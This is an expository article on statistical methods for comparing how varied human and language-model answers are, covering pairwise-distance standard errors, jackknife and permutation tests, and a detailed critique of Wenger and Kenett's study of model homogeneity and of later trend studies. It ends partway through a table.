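Another sample of people, models or prompts would have given a different score, so an investigator has to estimate how large a gap between two populations could arise by chance alone. The main mistake to avoid is counting pairs as if they were respondents. A sample of 102 people has 5,151 pairs, but each person appears in 101 of them, so one bizarre answer raises 101 distances.

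Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem when they correlate the brain activity of each pair of people who watched the same film. Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, warn against ever using a one-sample t-test on such pairs, because the test assumes far more independent observations than the study has.

### The standard error of a mean over pairs

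A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. To see how pairs affect it, suppose that each distance is the sum of an overall mean, an effect for each of the two people, and noise. Chen, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling the Relatedness among Correlations, Part III*, use this model for brain data. A person with a positive effect tends to be far from everybody. Two distances that share a person then have a correlation of

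correlation = (variance of personal effects) / (2 × variance of personal effects + variance of noise)

which cannot exceed 0.5. If personal effects and noise both have a standard deviation of 0.05, each has a variance of 0.0025, a single distance has a variance of 0.0075, and the correlation is 1/3.

The mean over all pairs is a U-statistic, the name for an average of some function over every pair in a sample. For n respondents drawn independently, *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) gives the standard formula:

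variance of the mean = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × V₁ + [4(n − 2) / (n(n − 1))] × V₂

Here V₁, the variance of a single distance, is 0.0075, and V₂, the variance across respondents of their expected distance to everybody else, is 0.0025.

- For 7 respondents: 0.0476 × 0.0075 + 0.476 × 0.0025 = 0.00155, so the standard error is 0.039.
- For 102 respondents: 0.000194 × 0.0075 + 0.0388 × 0.0025 = 0.0000985, so the standard error is 0.0099.

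An investigator who treated the pairs as independent would divide 0.0075 by the number of pairs and take the square root.

| Respondents | Pairs | Standard error, pairs treated as independent | Correct standard error | Independent distances that would be as informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 5 |
| 102 | 5,151 | 0.0012 | 0.0099 | 76 |

The mistake gets worse as the sample grows. With two samples of 102 people from the same population, a test that uses the smaller standard errors would give a false alarm about 81% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

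Suppose that 102 people have a mean distance of 0.60 and seven models have a mean distance of 0.54, a gap of 0.06. (These are the sample sizes in Wenger and Kenett's study, which used t-tests.) The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two means' squared standard errors. Treating pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.019 and a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.10, which would suggest a real difference. The correct standard error is 0.041. With seven models, the multiplier for a 95% interval is about 2.45 rather than 1.96, so the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.16 and includes zero. Recruiting 1,000 people instead of 102 would only lower the standard error to 0.039, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the models.

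Occasionally the pairs behave almost as if they were independent. For example, if half of a population says "doorstop" and the other half says "bookend", each person has the same average distance to everyone else, so V₂ is 0. But researchers can't assume this in advance, so the methods below estimate the dependence from the data.

### Leaving out one respondent at a time

The jackknife is the simplest sound method:

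1. Calculate the score from all n respondents.
2. Remove one respondent, with every pair that includes them, and recalculate. Put them back and do the same for each of the others.
3. Calculate standard error = √[(n − 1)/n × sum of squared differences between the n recalculated scores and their average].

For example, four respondents, A to D, might have pairwise distances of 0.5 (A–B), 0.6 (A–C), 0.9 (A–D), 0.4 (B–C), 0.8 (B–D) and 0.7 (C–D). The mean is 0.65. Without A it is 0.63, without B or C it is 0.73, and without D it is 0.50. The squared differences between these four means and 0.65 add up to 0.0367, so the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.0367) = 0.17. Treating the six pairs as independent would give 0.08.

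A t-test on each respondent's average distance from the others uses too small a standard error, about half what it should be in the model above. This is because the scores depend on one another, since A's score includes B's answer and B's includes A's. The problem is smaller for Doshi and Hauser's score, the cosine between a response and the average of the others. The mean of those cosines is roughly the length of the average embedding, which varies much as an ordinary average does, so the usual standard error is about right in large samples. This fits with what Nastase and colleagues report for brain data, where two-sample t-tests on scores of this kind give results close to those of permutation tests. Chen and colleagues, however, call t-tests on such scores problematic, citing earlier work that found too many false alarms. The jackknife takes a few lines of code, so there is little reason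 to use a t-test instead.

### Drawing some of the respondents

Another method is to draw many random subsets of the respondents, without replacement, and see how much the score varies. Boussioux and colleagues used both methods on their 73 AI-built websites, which had an order-2 Vendi score of 12.0.

| Method | Range for the Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Lowest and highest scores after leaving out one site | 11.7 to 12.4 |
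| Jackknife 95% interval | 9.1 to 15.0 |
| 1,000 random subsets of 66 sites | 11.0 to 12.8 |

The first range is not an interval for the score. Removing one site changes the score very little, and the jackknife formula scales these small changes up to the size of the error from sampling 73 sites.

The third range also needs scaling up. Any two subsets of 66 sites share at least 59, so their scores vary much less than scores from separate samples would. For a score that behaves roughly like an average, the correction is to multiply each subset's difference from the full score by √[b/(n − b)], where b is the subset size. Here the multiplier is √(66/7), or about 3.1, which widens the range from 1.8 to about 5.5, close to the jackknife's 5.9. Boussioux and colleagues report both intervals because neither is standard for this kind of score, but they left the second unscaled, so a reader who preferred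 it would think the result three times as precise as it is. If each subset contains half the respondents, the multiplier is 1 and no scaling is needed.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap is biased

The bootstrap, probably the most common way to get an interval, draws n respondents with replacement from the original n. Some respondents then appear twice or more, and the distance between two copies of one response is 0. Any two places in the new sample hold the same respondent with probability 1/n, so on average the mean distance shrinks:

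expected bootstrap mean = original mean × (n − 1)/n

The bootstrap lowers the mean distance by a seventh with seven models and by about 1% with 102 people. If both populations had a mean distance of 0.60, the bootstrap means would centre on 0.514 for the models and 0.594 for the people, a gap of 0.08 caused by the method alone.

Nastase and colleagues recommend correcting mean distance by leaving out any pair made of two copies of the same respondent. The Vendi score is calculated from the whole table of similarities, so those pairs can't simply be dropped. A bootstrap sample of the 73 websites would contain only about 46 different ones, so Boussioux and colleagues avoided the bootstrap.

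Resampling the pairs is worse than either version because it repeats the original mistake of treating distances that share a person as independent.

Real duplicates, such as "doorstop" written independently by two people, belong in the data. Nielsen and colleagues warn that deleting duplicates or near-duplicates, a routine step in their field, distorts any measure of diversity.

### Shuffling the labels

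A permutation test asks how often a gap as large as the observed one would appear if the labels "person" and "model" meant nothing.

1. Calculate all the distances, including those between a person and a model. For 102 people and seven models, that is 5,886 pairs.
2. Shuffle the 109 labels among the respondents, so that each respondent's distances move together.
3. Recalculate the two within-group means and the gap between them.
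4. Repeat 10,000 times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one) / 10,001.

The test is exact only if people's and models' answers come from the same distribution in every respect, not just with the same mean distance. *Randomization Inference* (2024) works out what happens otherwise. For a difference between two averages, the true variance is

(variance in group 1)/n₁ + (variance in group 2)/n₂

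but shuffling in effect swaps the sample sizes and estimates

(variance in group 1)/n₂ + (variance in group 2)/n₁

The standard error from shuffling matches the true one if the groups have equal sizes or equal variances. With seven models and 102 people, the two can differ widely. Suppose the mean distances are equal, personal effects have a standard deviation of 0.10 among models and 0.05 among people, and there is no noise. The gap's true standard error is then 0.076, but shuffling gives 0.043, so a 5% test would give a false alarm about 27% of the time. If the effects instead vary less among models than among people, shuffling overstates the standard error and the test will miss real differences.

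The remedy is to divide the gap by its standard error, recalculating both after every shuffle. The test then stays exact when the two distributions are the same, and is approximately correct in large samples when only their means are the same. With only seven models, the p-value is still rough.

Shuffling has another weakness here. If people mostly write about rivers and models mostly write about weaving, the two populations could still be equally varied around their usual subjects. The shuffled groups would mix the two subjects, and the distances within each group would depend largely on how many responses about each subject it happened to contain.

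### Tests of spread from ecology

Ecologists usually use PERMDISP to compare how much groups vary when the groups also differ in their averages. PRIMER-e's *2.1 General description* explains that the test calculates each observation's distance from the centre of its own group, then compares the groups' average distances with an analysis of variance. The river and weaving groups would therefore not look different merely because their centres are in different places. The p-value can come from standard tables or from shuffling the residuals, which are what remains of the data after the test has removed the group averages.

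PERMDISP is easiest to interpret with straight-line distances, so the investigator should scale every embedding to length 1 and use √(2 × cosine distance), which is the straight-line distance between them. Roy, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DTH*, note that it is not completely clear what PERMDISP tests with other kinds of distance. The test also calculates the centre from the same responses, which pulls it towards them and makes the distances too small. This matters most with small, unequal samples, according to the manual for a free version of the test on RDocumentation. An optional setting corrects for it by multiplying the distances by √[n/(n − 1)]. That adds 8% for seven models and 0.5% for 102 people, so leaving the setting off would make the models look less varied than they are.

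Gijbels and Omelka (2012), in *Testing for homogeneity of multivariate dispersions using dissimilarity measures*, compare the mean distances within groups, so their test statistic doesn't require calculating each group's centre. Their shuffling procedure allows for groups with different locations and keeps the false-alarm rate close to its target even in small samples. Their test is probably the best match for mean pairwise distance.

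Both tests can miss a difference in the pattern of distances, such as the one between the two-idea and four-idea sets of brick uses. Roy and colleagues' test compares the whole distribution of within-group distances. It gave a p-value of 0.024 on gut bacteria from 32 patients with Crohn's disease and 20 with ulcerative colitis, while PERMDISP and both versions of Gijbels and Omelka's test gave p-values between 0.10 and 0.13. One example does not show that it is the better test. A significant result also shows only that the distributions differ, not which group is more diverse.

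### Samples of different sizes

The mean over distinct pairs has the same expected value for seven respondents as for 102. Rao's entropy also includes each response paired with itself, so its expected value shrinks by a factor of (n − 1)/n, as it does in the bootstrap.

Vendi scores and counts of ideas grow with sample size. If every pair of responses has a similarity of 0.70, seven responses have a Vendi score of 2.8 and 102 responses have a score of 7.2. If a population has 20 equally common ideas, seven respondents will name about six of them and 102 will name nearly all.

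The solution is to compare samples of the same size. The investigator draws seven of the 102 people at random, without replacement, and calculates their score. After repeating this 1,000 times, the investigator compares the average score with the models' score. Nielsen and colleagues had from a few hundred to tens of thousands of virus samples a week, so they likewise averaged Vendi scores over subsets of 100.

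The subsets also give a simple check on the difference. If only 10 of the 1,000 groups of seven people score as low as the seven models, seven people drawn at random would rarely be as alike as the models. The check does not show how another seven models would score.

### Prompts are a sample too

A test over respondents shows whether the populations differ on the prompts in the study. Most researchers want to draw conclusions about open-ended prompts in general, which makes the choice of prompts another source of chance error. This error can be large, as the differences among Schaeffer and colleagues' 12 topics suggest.

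Suppose the gap between people and models on six prompts is 0.14, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.01 and −0.02. The average is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.059, so the standard error from prompts is 0.059/√6 = 0.024. With six prompts, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57, so the interval runs from about 0 to 0.12. Even with unlimited respondents, the average gap would remain uncertain if the gap varied this much between the six prompts.

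That interval does not fully account for the choice of respondents. If the same people answer every prompt and one of them is always eccentric, all six gaps shift together, so the differences between prompts do not reveal the shift. *Uniform inference for $U$-statistics of exchangeable arrays under degeneracy* (2026) describes a jackknife for data arranged in rows and columns, here respondents and prompts. It leaves out one respondent at a time, then one prompt at a time, and adds the two variances. If the standard error is 0.041 from respondents and 0.024 from prompts, the combined standard error is √(0.041² + 0.024²) = 0.048. This tends to be slightly too large, because quirks of one respondent on one prompt count in both variances.

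A mixed-effects model is the alternative for anyone who also wants to adjust for age, language or response length. It estimates the gap between populations while treating respondents and prompts as random draws:

distance = mean + population effect + effect of respondent i + effect of respondent j + prompt effect + prompt's effect on the gap + noise

It is easy to forget to include the prompt's effect on the gap between people and language models. A statistical model without this effect accounts for some prompts producing more varied answers than others, but it assumes that the gap is the same on every prompt, which makes the interval too narrow.

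These models have practical problems. Standard software treats the first and second members of a pair as if they came from different lists, so Chen and colleagues had to enter every pair twice to keep the two balanced. They also found that complicated models make it difficult or impossible to work out the degrees of freedom for a test. For text, the assumption that personal effects add up is also questionable. Under the model, two eccentric respondents should be especially far apart, but if both compare time to a pickpocket, their distance is close to 0. The jackknife does not need this assumption.

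### Related models

All these methods assume that respondents are independent draws, which is doubtful for models, especially those from one developer. In the extreme case where six models are three identical pairs, the sample has only three independent models, and the standard error is about 1.4 times what the formula for six gives. The duplicates also lower the mean distance.

One response is to leave out one developer at a time in the jackknife, or to resample so that each model family has equal weight. With four or five developers the interval will be very wide, which fairly reflects the evidence if the claim is about language models in general, including future ones.

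If the claim is only about the seven models tested, they are the entire population, so choosing them adds no sampling error. The uncertainty then comes from the prompts, the people and the repeated runs of each model. Both claims are reasonable, but a paper should not calculate the narrow interval for these seven models and then draw a conclusion about models in general. Similarly, fifty runs of a single model support a conclusion about that model only.

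### Effect sizes

Papers often divide a gap by a standard deviation to show how large it is. With pairs, the resulting effect size is hard to interpret because it depends on how many prompts each distance is averaged over. In the earlier example, the gap is 0.06 and the standard deviation of a single distance is 0.087, so the effect size is 0.69. If the investigator first averaged each pair's distance over 25 prompts, and personal effects and noise were independent from prompt to prompt, the gap would still be 0.06, but the standard deviation would fall to 0.017 and the effect size would rise to 3.5.

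Readers also tend to think an effect size describes individuals, but the standard deviation here describes pairs. Reports are clearer when they give the gap in its original units next to a familiar comparison, such as the usual difference between two random halves of the human sample. They can also give the chance that two random people's answers are further apart than two random models' answers. In the example, this chance is about 69% if distances follow a normal distribution, and it would be 50% if there were no difference. The interval for this chance must still come from resampling respondents.

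### What to report

- The number of respondents in each population, the number of developers behind the models, and the number of prompts. The number of pairs can be left to a footnote.
- Each population's score and the gap between them, with an interval that covers respondents and, if the claim goes beyond the prompts tested, prompts as well.
- The gap on every prompt, including any on which models were more varied.
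- What the method removed or shuffled: respondents, developers, prompts or runs. For subsets, also their size and whether the interval was rescaled.
- For Vendi scores and counts of ideas, the common sample size.
- Whether the investigator chose the score and the test before seeing the results.

If both standard errors in the invented study apply to the average over its six prompts, a complete result might read: "Mean distance was 0.60 among 102 people and 0.54 among seven models from five developers. The gap was 0.06, with a jackknife standard error of 0.048 over respondents and prompts, and it was positive on five of the six prompts."

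## A comparison of 102 people and seven language models, checked step by step

Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models' responses. Wenger and Kenett collected both, and concluded that different models' answers to creativity tests resemble one another much more than different people's answers do. They posted a preprint in 2025, and PNAS Nexus published a revised version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, in March 2026. The published version keeps the main finding and adds tests of temperature. The detailed figures below come from the preprint.

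### How the study worked

Wenger and Kenett recruited 114 fluent English speakers through Prolific and removed 12 who finished in under five minutes or failed attention checks. They tested 22 models but used only seven in the main comparison, one from each developer: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Command R Plus, Jamba 1.5 Large and Phi 3 Medium. All seven date from 2024.

People and models took the Alternative Uses Task with five objects (book, fork, table, hammer and pants), Forward Flow with five seed words, and the Divergent Association Task once. Wenger and Kenett then measured variety in three steps:

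1. For each prompt, they joined all of a respondent's answers into one string, leaving out punctuation and common function words.
2. They turned the string into a single embedding with all-MiniLM-L6-v2.
3. They calculated the cosine distance between every two people, and between every two models, on the same prompt.

A person who lists doorstop, fan and kindling as uses for a book therefore gets one embedding, for "doorstop fan kindling". Each distance is measured between two whole lists, so it doesn't show how many ideas they share. But the strings are short enough for the embedding model to process in full.

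Wenger and Kenett also scored individual originality with word vectors. For the alternative uses test, the score was the distance between the object and the words of each use. For the other two tests, they used the standard scores.

| Test | Mean distance, models | Mean distance, people | Gap | Originality, models | Originality, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 0.279 | 0.711 | 0.696 |
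| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 0.301 | 0.603 | 0.637 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.665 | 0.819 | 0.154 | 0.801 | 0.753 |

Models and people have similar average originality, though models score 0.77 standard deviations higher on the Divergent Association Task, close to the usual threshold for a large effect. On that test, a typical model's ten words are further apart in meaning than a typical person's, but the models' lists are more similar to one another than people's lists are.

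Shared words explain at least some of this. Wenger and Kenett counted the words that two respondents had in common and found far more overlap between models than between people on all three tests. On the Divergent Association Task, the gap of 0.154 might mean that two models share about one and a half more words than two people do. This rough estimate assumes that a list's embedding is the average of ten unrelated word embeddings, so that each shared word raises the cosine between two lists by 0.10. Answers from a single model can overlap far more. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, found "ocean" in over 90% of GPT-4-turbo's answers to this test.

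Publicity about the study claimed more than these numbers support. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* quotes Wenger saying that models are "less creative as a population than humans", but the study measured how varied the answers were, and the models' originality was higher than the humans' on two of the three tests. Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought* says that 100 AIs would all give the same clever answers, which would require the mean distance between models to be 0.

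### Three wordings, then one-word answers

Forward Flow and the Divergent Association Task require single words, so the form of the responses can hardly vary. Alternative uses can be any length, and the models wrote longer ones than people did with Wenger and Kenett's first prompt. Wenger and Kenett rewrote the prompt twice to bring the lengths closer. As a last check, they kept only one-word uses.

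| Alternative uses included | Models | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording: "short sentences or phrases", with examples | 0.427 | 0.738 | 0.311 |
| Second wording: words or phrases, with shorter examples | 0.466 | 0.738 | 0.272 |
| Third wording: words or phrases, no examples | 0.459 | 0.738 | 0.279 |
| Third wording, one-word uses only | 0.708 | 0.850 | 0.142 |

Wenger and Kenett used the third wording for their main results because the models' answers to it came closest to people's in word count. They concluded that structure has only a small effect and that the models do suggest similar things. The first three rows support this, since rewording the prompt changed the models' mean distance by at most 0.039. But in the last row the gap falls by half, and the preprint does not discuss this drop. Perhaps the form of the answers, or the amount of text, accounts for a good part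 of the original gap.

The halving of the gap is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Distances rose for both people and models when only single words remained, and distances have less room to differ as they approach those of unrelated texts. Similarity was 0.541 for models and 0.262 for people in the full comparison, and 0.292 and 0.150 with one-word uses, so models were about twice as similar as people both times. That ratio is also a poor guide, because it depends on how similar the embedding model rates unrelated strings. If unrelated strings score 0.10, subtracting that from every figure gives a ratio of 2.7 in the full comparison and 3.8 with one-word uses.

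Keeping only one-word uses also changes which ideas are compared, since the filter keeps "doorstop" but drops "prop up a wobbly table". If models agree most on uses that take several words to describe, the filter would shrink the gap by removing those ideas.

#### How many uses were in each list?

The number of uses in each string could matter more than the length of each use. Wenger and Kenett asked for up to ten uses, and the preprint gives the number of words per use but not the number of uses per respondent. Long lists tend to resemble each other more than short ones do, because what is peculiar to each use partly cancels out. Suppose a list's embedding is the average of its uses' embeddings, and any two uses have a cosine of s, whether or not they come from the same list. Two lists of k uses then have

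cosine = (k × s) / (1 + (k − 1) × s)

If people give seven uses each, s must be 0.048 to produce their observed similarity of 0.262. Lists of ten uses with the same s have a cosine similarity of 0.34, or a distance of 0.66. The table repeats this calculation for shorter human lists, assuming that every model gives ten uses and that models' ideas are as varied as people's.

| Uses per person | Expected distance between models | Share of the 0.279 gap explained |
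|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.66 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 100% |

If people averaged only three uses, list length alone could produce the whole gap. That seems unlikely. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Wenger co-authored, people had three minutes per object and gave about seven uses. The calculation is also approximate, because a sentence embedding model does not simply average the parts of a string. Still, the alternative-uses result cannot establish even the direction of the difference until somebody reports the list lengths.

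Form and list length are much less of a concern in the other two tests. Everybody was supposed to give ten words on the Divergent Association Task. In Forward Flow, people had room for about 20 words, and the prompt told models to stop after at least 22. By the same formula, two extra words would create a gap of about 0.01, while the observed gap in Forward Flow was 0.301. This is the largest of the three gaps, and neither form nor list length can explain much of it, which is good evidence for Wenger and Kenett's reading.

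Two further analyses of the existing answers could settle how much of the alternative-uses gap is real:

- Draw the same number of uses, perhaps five, from every respondent. Embed each use separately, and match it with the closest use in the other respondent's list. If the gap stays near 0.28 with one embedding per list but equal numbers of uses, list length was not the cause.
- Have people label the idea behind each use, so that "doorstop" and "hold a door open" count as one. Then compare how often two models share an idea with how often two people do, first for all uses and then for one-word uses. If the models' excess is the same in both, the halving came from form, the amount of text or the scale of the embeddings. If the excess also halves, the filter removed ideas on which the models agree.

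### Different instructions for people and models

The preprint's appendix shows that Wenger and Kenett asked people for "as many creative uses" as they could think of, but asked the models only for uses. The models might have given less conventional answers if they had received the same instructions as people.

Tests with different system prompts give an idea of how much this matters. The standard prompt was "You are a helpful assistant."

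| System prompt | Models' mean distance | Gap from people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.459 | 0.279 |
| Asks for imaginative, outside-the-box answers | 0.503 | 0.235 |
| Also announces a creativity assessment and offers $200 for the top score | 0.576 | 0.162 |
| Asks for bland, unoriginal answers | 0.492 | 0.246 |

According to the preprint, the creative prompts did not substantially improve variety. But the strongest one closed 42% of the gap between models and people, which is a lot for a few sentences of instruction. Even asking for bland answers made the models more varied, by 0.033, so some of the improvement may come simply from changing the prompt. The models were still less varied than people with every prompt. The instructions therefore probably affect the size of the gap on alternative uses, but they can't explain the gap on the Divergent Association Task, where people and models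 got almost the same rules.

The creative prompts and the one-word filter each reduced the gap to about 0.15. Wenger and Kenett did not combine them, so their joint effect is unknown.

The published version also tested higher temperatures. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, reports that raising the temperature made responses more varied but quickly turned them into gibberish, as in Dong and Yakura's metaphor study. Dolan also reports that Wenger and Kenett acknowledge using only verbal tasks and only commercial models with safety training, so base models might behave differently.

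### Models from one developer

Wenger and Kenett chose one model per developer in case related models gave unusually similar answers. To check, they compared five Llama models with the seven unrelated ones on ten objects. The mean distance was 0.441 for the Llama models and 0.445 for the unrelated ones, a difference far too small to detect with so few models. The preprint nevertheless describes the Llama models as slightly less varied, because most of their distances were lower and a few high ones pulled up the average. According to Dolan's account of the published version, answers were more alike among models from the same company.

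The preprint's averages suggest that models from seven developers were hardly more varied than five models from Meta. Hao found a clearer similarity among OpenAI's models, but by comparing repeated replies to chat messages instead of lists of uses. The preprint reports no distances between repeated answers from one model, so it cannot show how much switching models adds to variety.

### Older human answers

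Some Prolific participants may have used chatbots, so Wenger and Kenett compared their sample with answers that earlier researchers had collected in person before chatbots became common. These came from 92 people for alternative uses, 146 for Forward Flow and 141 for the Divergent Association Task. The earlier participants were individually more original on all three tests. As a group, their answers were more varied than the Prolific sample's on alternative uses and less varied on the other two tests.

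Using the older answers would therefore widen the gap on alternative uses and narrow it on the other tests. Wenger and Kenett call the differences slight, but their text does not give the older samples' mean distances or their gap from the models. The check makes it unlikely that chatbot use produced the finding, but it does not show how large the gap would be in a sample less affected by it.

The size of the difference between people and models can vary a lot from one data set to another. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed two earlier sets of human and model answers, calculating each answer's similarity to the centre of all the others. In data from Hubert and colleagues, people scored 0.334 and GPT-4 scored 0.519. In data from Stevenson and colleagues, people scored 0.414 and the older GPT-3 scored 0.435. The model's answers were more alike than people's in both sets, but the gap was nearly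 nine times as large in the first. Each comparison used repeated answers from a single model, so these figures are only partial evidence about whether different models agree.

### How much could be chance?

Wenger and Kenett compared the two sets of distances with Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spreads, and treated the pairs as independent. For alternative uses, the p-value was about 4 × 10⁻⁸⁰, which implies far more certainty than seven models can support.

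The reported degrees of freedom, which should reflect the number of independent observations, are also puzzling. There are 21 pairs of models per prompt, or 105 over five prompts, and many more human pairs. Welch's test should therefore have about 105 degrees of freedom for alternative uses and Forward Flow, and about 20 for the Divergent Association Task. The preprint gives 10,078, 90 and 30, respectively. It also states the hypothesis backwards, predicting that models vary more than people, which must be a slip.

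A more cautious alternative to these tests is to use the largest possible standard error. By the variance formula for pairs, the standard error of a mean distance is at most the standard deviation of a single distance times √(2/n), where n is the number of respondents. For alternative uses, the gap is 0.279, which the preprint reports as 2.2 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.279/2.2 = 0.127.

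- Models: 0.127 × √(2/7) = 0.068
- People: 0.127 × √(2/102) = 0.018
- Gap: √(0.068² + 0.018²) = 0.070

With the multiplier of 2.45 for seven models, the 95% interval is 0.279 ± 0.17. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Comparison | Gap | Worst-case 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.279 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Forward Flow | 0.301 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.154 | 0.01 to 0.30 |
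| Alternative uses, one word only | 0.142 | −0.03 to 0.32 |

These intervals assume that distances between models vary about as much as the pooled distances do. They are probably too wide, particularly where averaging over five prompts would remove some of the noise, but they show that the mistake makes the gaps look far more precise than they are. The direction of the gaps still holds on all three tests, though only barely on the Divergent Association Task.

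The evidence from the one-word control is weaker. This control is Wenger and Kenett's strictest test of whether the difference remains once form is removed, and in the worst case its interval includes zero. Leaving out one model at a time would give a better interval from the same data. The intervals also don't account for the choice of prompts. The Divergent Association Task has only one prompt, so this study can't show how much the gap on that task depends on the prompt's wording.

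### One embedding model for every result

All three gaps were measured with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, using one embedding per list. If that model places chatbot-like lists close together, it could create the difference on every test. Single embeddings also agreed less with human ratings than sentence matching did in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, where eight annotators rated how similar 90 pairs of responses were in meaning. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.417 for embeddings of whole responses and 0.606 for sentence-by-sentence matching with the same embedding model. Those responses were ordinary chatbot answers, longer than lists of uses, so sentence matching might bring a smaller improvement for those lists.

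The best check so far comes from Moon and colleagues, who embedded each use separately with three other embedding models. They scored each use on how isolated it was from dense clusters of uses and how weakly it belonged to any one cluster, then averaged the scores for each respondent. A higher average means that the respondent's uses lie further from the common ideas in the combined human and model answers.

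One comparison used lists of uses for a brick from 240 people and 66 models. It matched the models with 66 people drawn at random, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. People scored higher by a median of 1.51 standardised units, and the difference was between 1.42 and 1.61 in 95% of the draws. Every draw included the same 66 models, so that range reflects only the choice of people. The models gave ten uses each, compared with seven for people, so more of the clusters may have formed around models' ideas, leaving people's uses outside them.

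A second comparison avoids that imbalance. For each human list of uses for a brick or a knife, Moon and colleagues had GPT-5-mini produce a list with the same number of uses. In equal-sized samples, people still scored higher, by 1.30. This comparison uses repeated answers from one model, while the first uses different models, so they have different weaknesses. Together they make it unlikely that unequal lists or a quirk of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 reversed the direction of Wenger and Kenett's result. They do not show how much of the original 0.279 is real, because their score is on another scale. Both comparisons also kept each use in its original wording, so a phrasing style that models share could still contribute to the difference. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) again used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and joined lists in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, a study of trends that Wenger also co-wrote,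 and left checks on length and structure for later.

Moon and colleagues also tested whether people look more varied only because some of them give bad answers. Among the 240 people, those whose uses were further from the 66 models' ideas got somewhat higher originality ratings from human judges (0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of distance). But judges might rate a useless idea as original, so this result does not rule out careless answers. Better evidence comes from a task in which 1,018 students advised a woman whose roommate was stealing food from the pizzeria where they both worked. Moon and colleagues measured how far each student's answer was from GPT-5-mini's. This distance had almost no relation to human ratings of the advice's quality (0.02 standard deviations).

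## Whether models are growing more alike

In 2026, two research groups tested whether newer models give more similar answers to open-ended prompts than older ones did. In August, Patel and colleagues reported that answers from different developers' models had moved closer together since 2023. In November, Qiu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* that responses had moved closer together when compared using embeddings of the whole response, but further apart when compared sentence by sentence.

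### Sixty-eight models over three years

Patel and colleagues collected one response per prompt from 68 models by 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The prompts were ten objects from the Alternative Uses Task and 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat. The models came out in 27 different months, which Patel and colleagues divided in order into nine bins of three. Within each bin, they calculated the cosine distance between every two models from different developers, averaged over the prompts. They then fitted a straight line by least squares, which chooses a and b to make the total of the squared gaps between the line and the observed distances as small as possible:

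distance between two models = a + b × bin number

| Prompts | Pairs of models | Distance in first bin | Distance in last bin | Slope per bin (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 273 | About 0.50 | Below 0.40 | −0.01385 |
| Infinity-Chat | 268 | About 0.34 | Just above 0.32 | −0.00167 |

The slopes amount to falls of 0.11 and 0.013 over the eight steps from the first bin to the last. Releases were rarer at first, so the early bins cover more time and the slopes are not yearly rates.

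Developers with many models would dominate a simple regression. If a bin holds six models from one developer, two from another and one from a third, 18 of the 20 pairs from different developers include one of the six. Patel and colleagues therefore drew one model per developer at random in each bin, fitted the line, and repeated this 1,000 times. The slope was negative in every draw for both sets of prompts.

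The interval from these draws reflects only the choice of model within each developer. It leaves out the choice of developers, the choice of prompts (which matters with only ten objects), and the randomness of each response, since every model answered once. In the invented bin, the third developer's only model would appear in all 1,000 draws. This lack of alternatives is a particular problem in the earliest bins, which contain few models and include the pairs with the most influence on the slope. Patel and colleagues say that the resampling reduces this influence, but it cannot show how the line would change with different early models if there are hardly any others to draw.

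The fall in distance on alternative uses could also come from longer lists. Patel and colleagues, like Wenger and Kenett, embedded all of a model's uses for an object as one text, and they did not adjust for length. By the formula for joined lists in the previous section, a distance of 0.50 between lists of ten uses implies a cosine of 0.09 between single uses. With that cosine between single uses, lists of 15 would be 0.40 apart. Going from ten uses to 15 could therefore produce nearly the whole fall, even if the ideas were as varied as before.

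Nor can one response per prompt show whether the models moved towards each other or each became more repetitive. For embeddings of length 1,

distance between two models = average distance within them + half the squared distance between their average embeddings

If the distance within each model falls from 0.20 to 0.12 and the last term stays at 0.20, the distance between the models falls from 0.40 to 0.32, even though their typical answers are no closer together. Distinguishing the two explanations requires repeated responses from each model.

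### What people judge to be similar

Qiu and colleagues collected repeated responses and scored them on 25 measures in five groups: semantic, lexical, syntactic, structural, and stylistic and presentational. They first checked the measures against the ratings of the 90 response pairs from the previous section. The pairs came from Infinity-Chat, and the researchers edited some responses to vary the form. Three annotators rated each pair from 1 to 5 for overall similarity and, a day later, for similarity in meaning and in form separately.

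One pair shows how far embedding similarity can differ from a reader's judgment. Both responses explain what a linear graph is, and their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.85. But one correctly gives each end point one connection, while the other wrongly gives every point two. They also differ greatly in length and layout. The average ratings were 3 for meaning, 1 for form and 2 overall.

| Measure | Rank correlation with judged meaning (95% interval) | Rank correlation with judged form (95% interval) |
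|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole responses | 0.417 (0.220 to 0.586) | 0.140 (−0.073 to 0.340) |
| Sentence matching | 0.606 (0.462 to 0.722) | 0.263 (0.059 to 0.448) |
| BLEU (shared runs of up to four words) | 0.538 (0.358 to 0.688) | 0.325 (0.104 to 0.514) |
| Whether both or neither use lists | 0.161 (−0.053 to 0.365) | 0.590 (0.458 to 0.708) |

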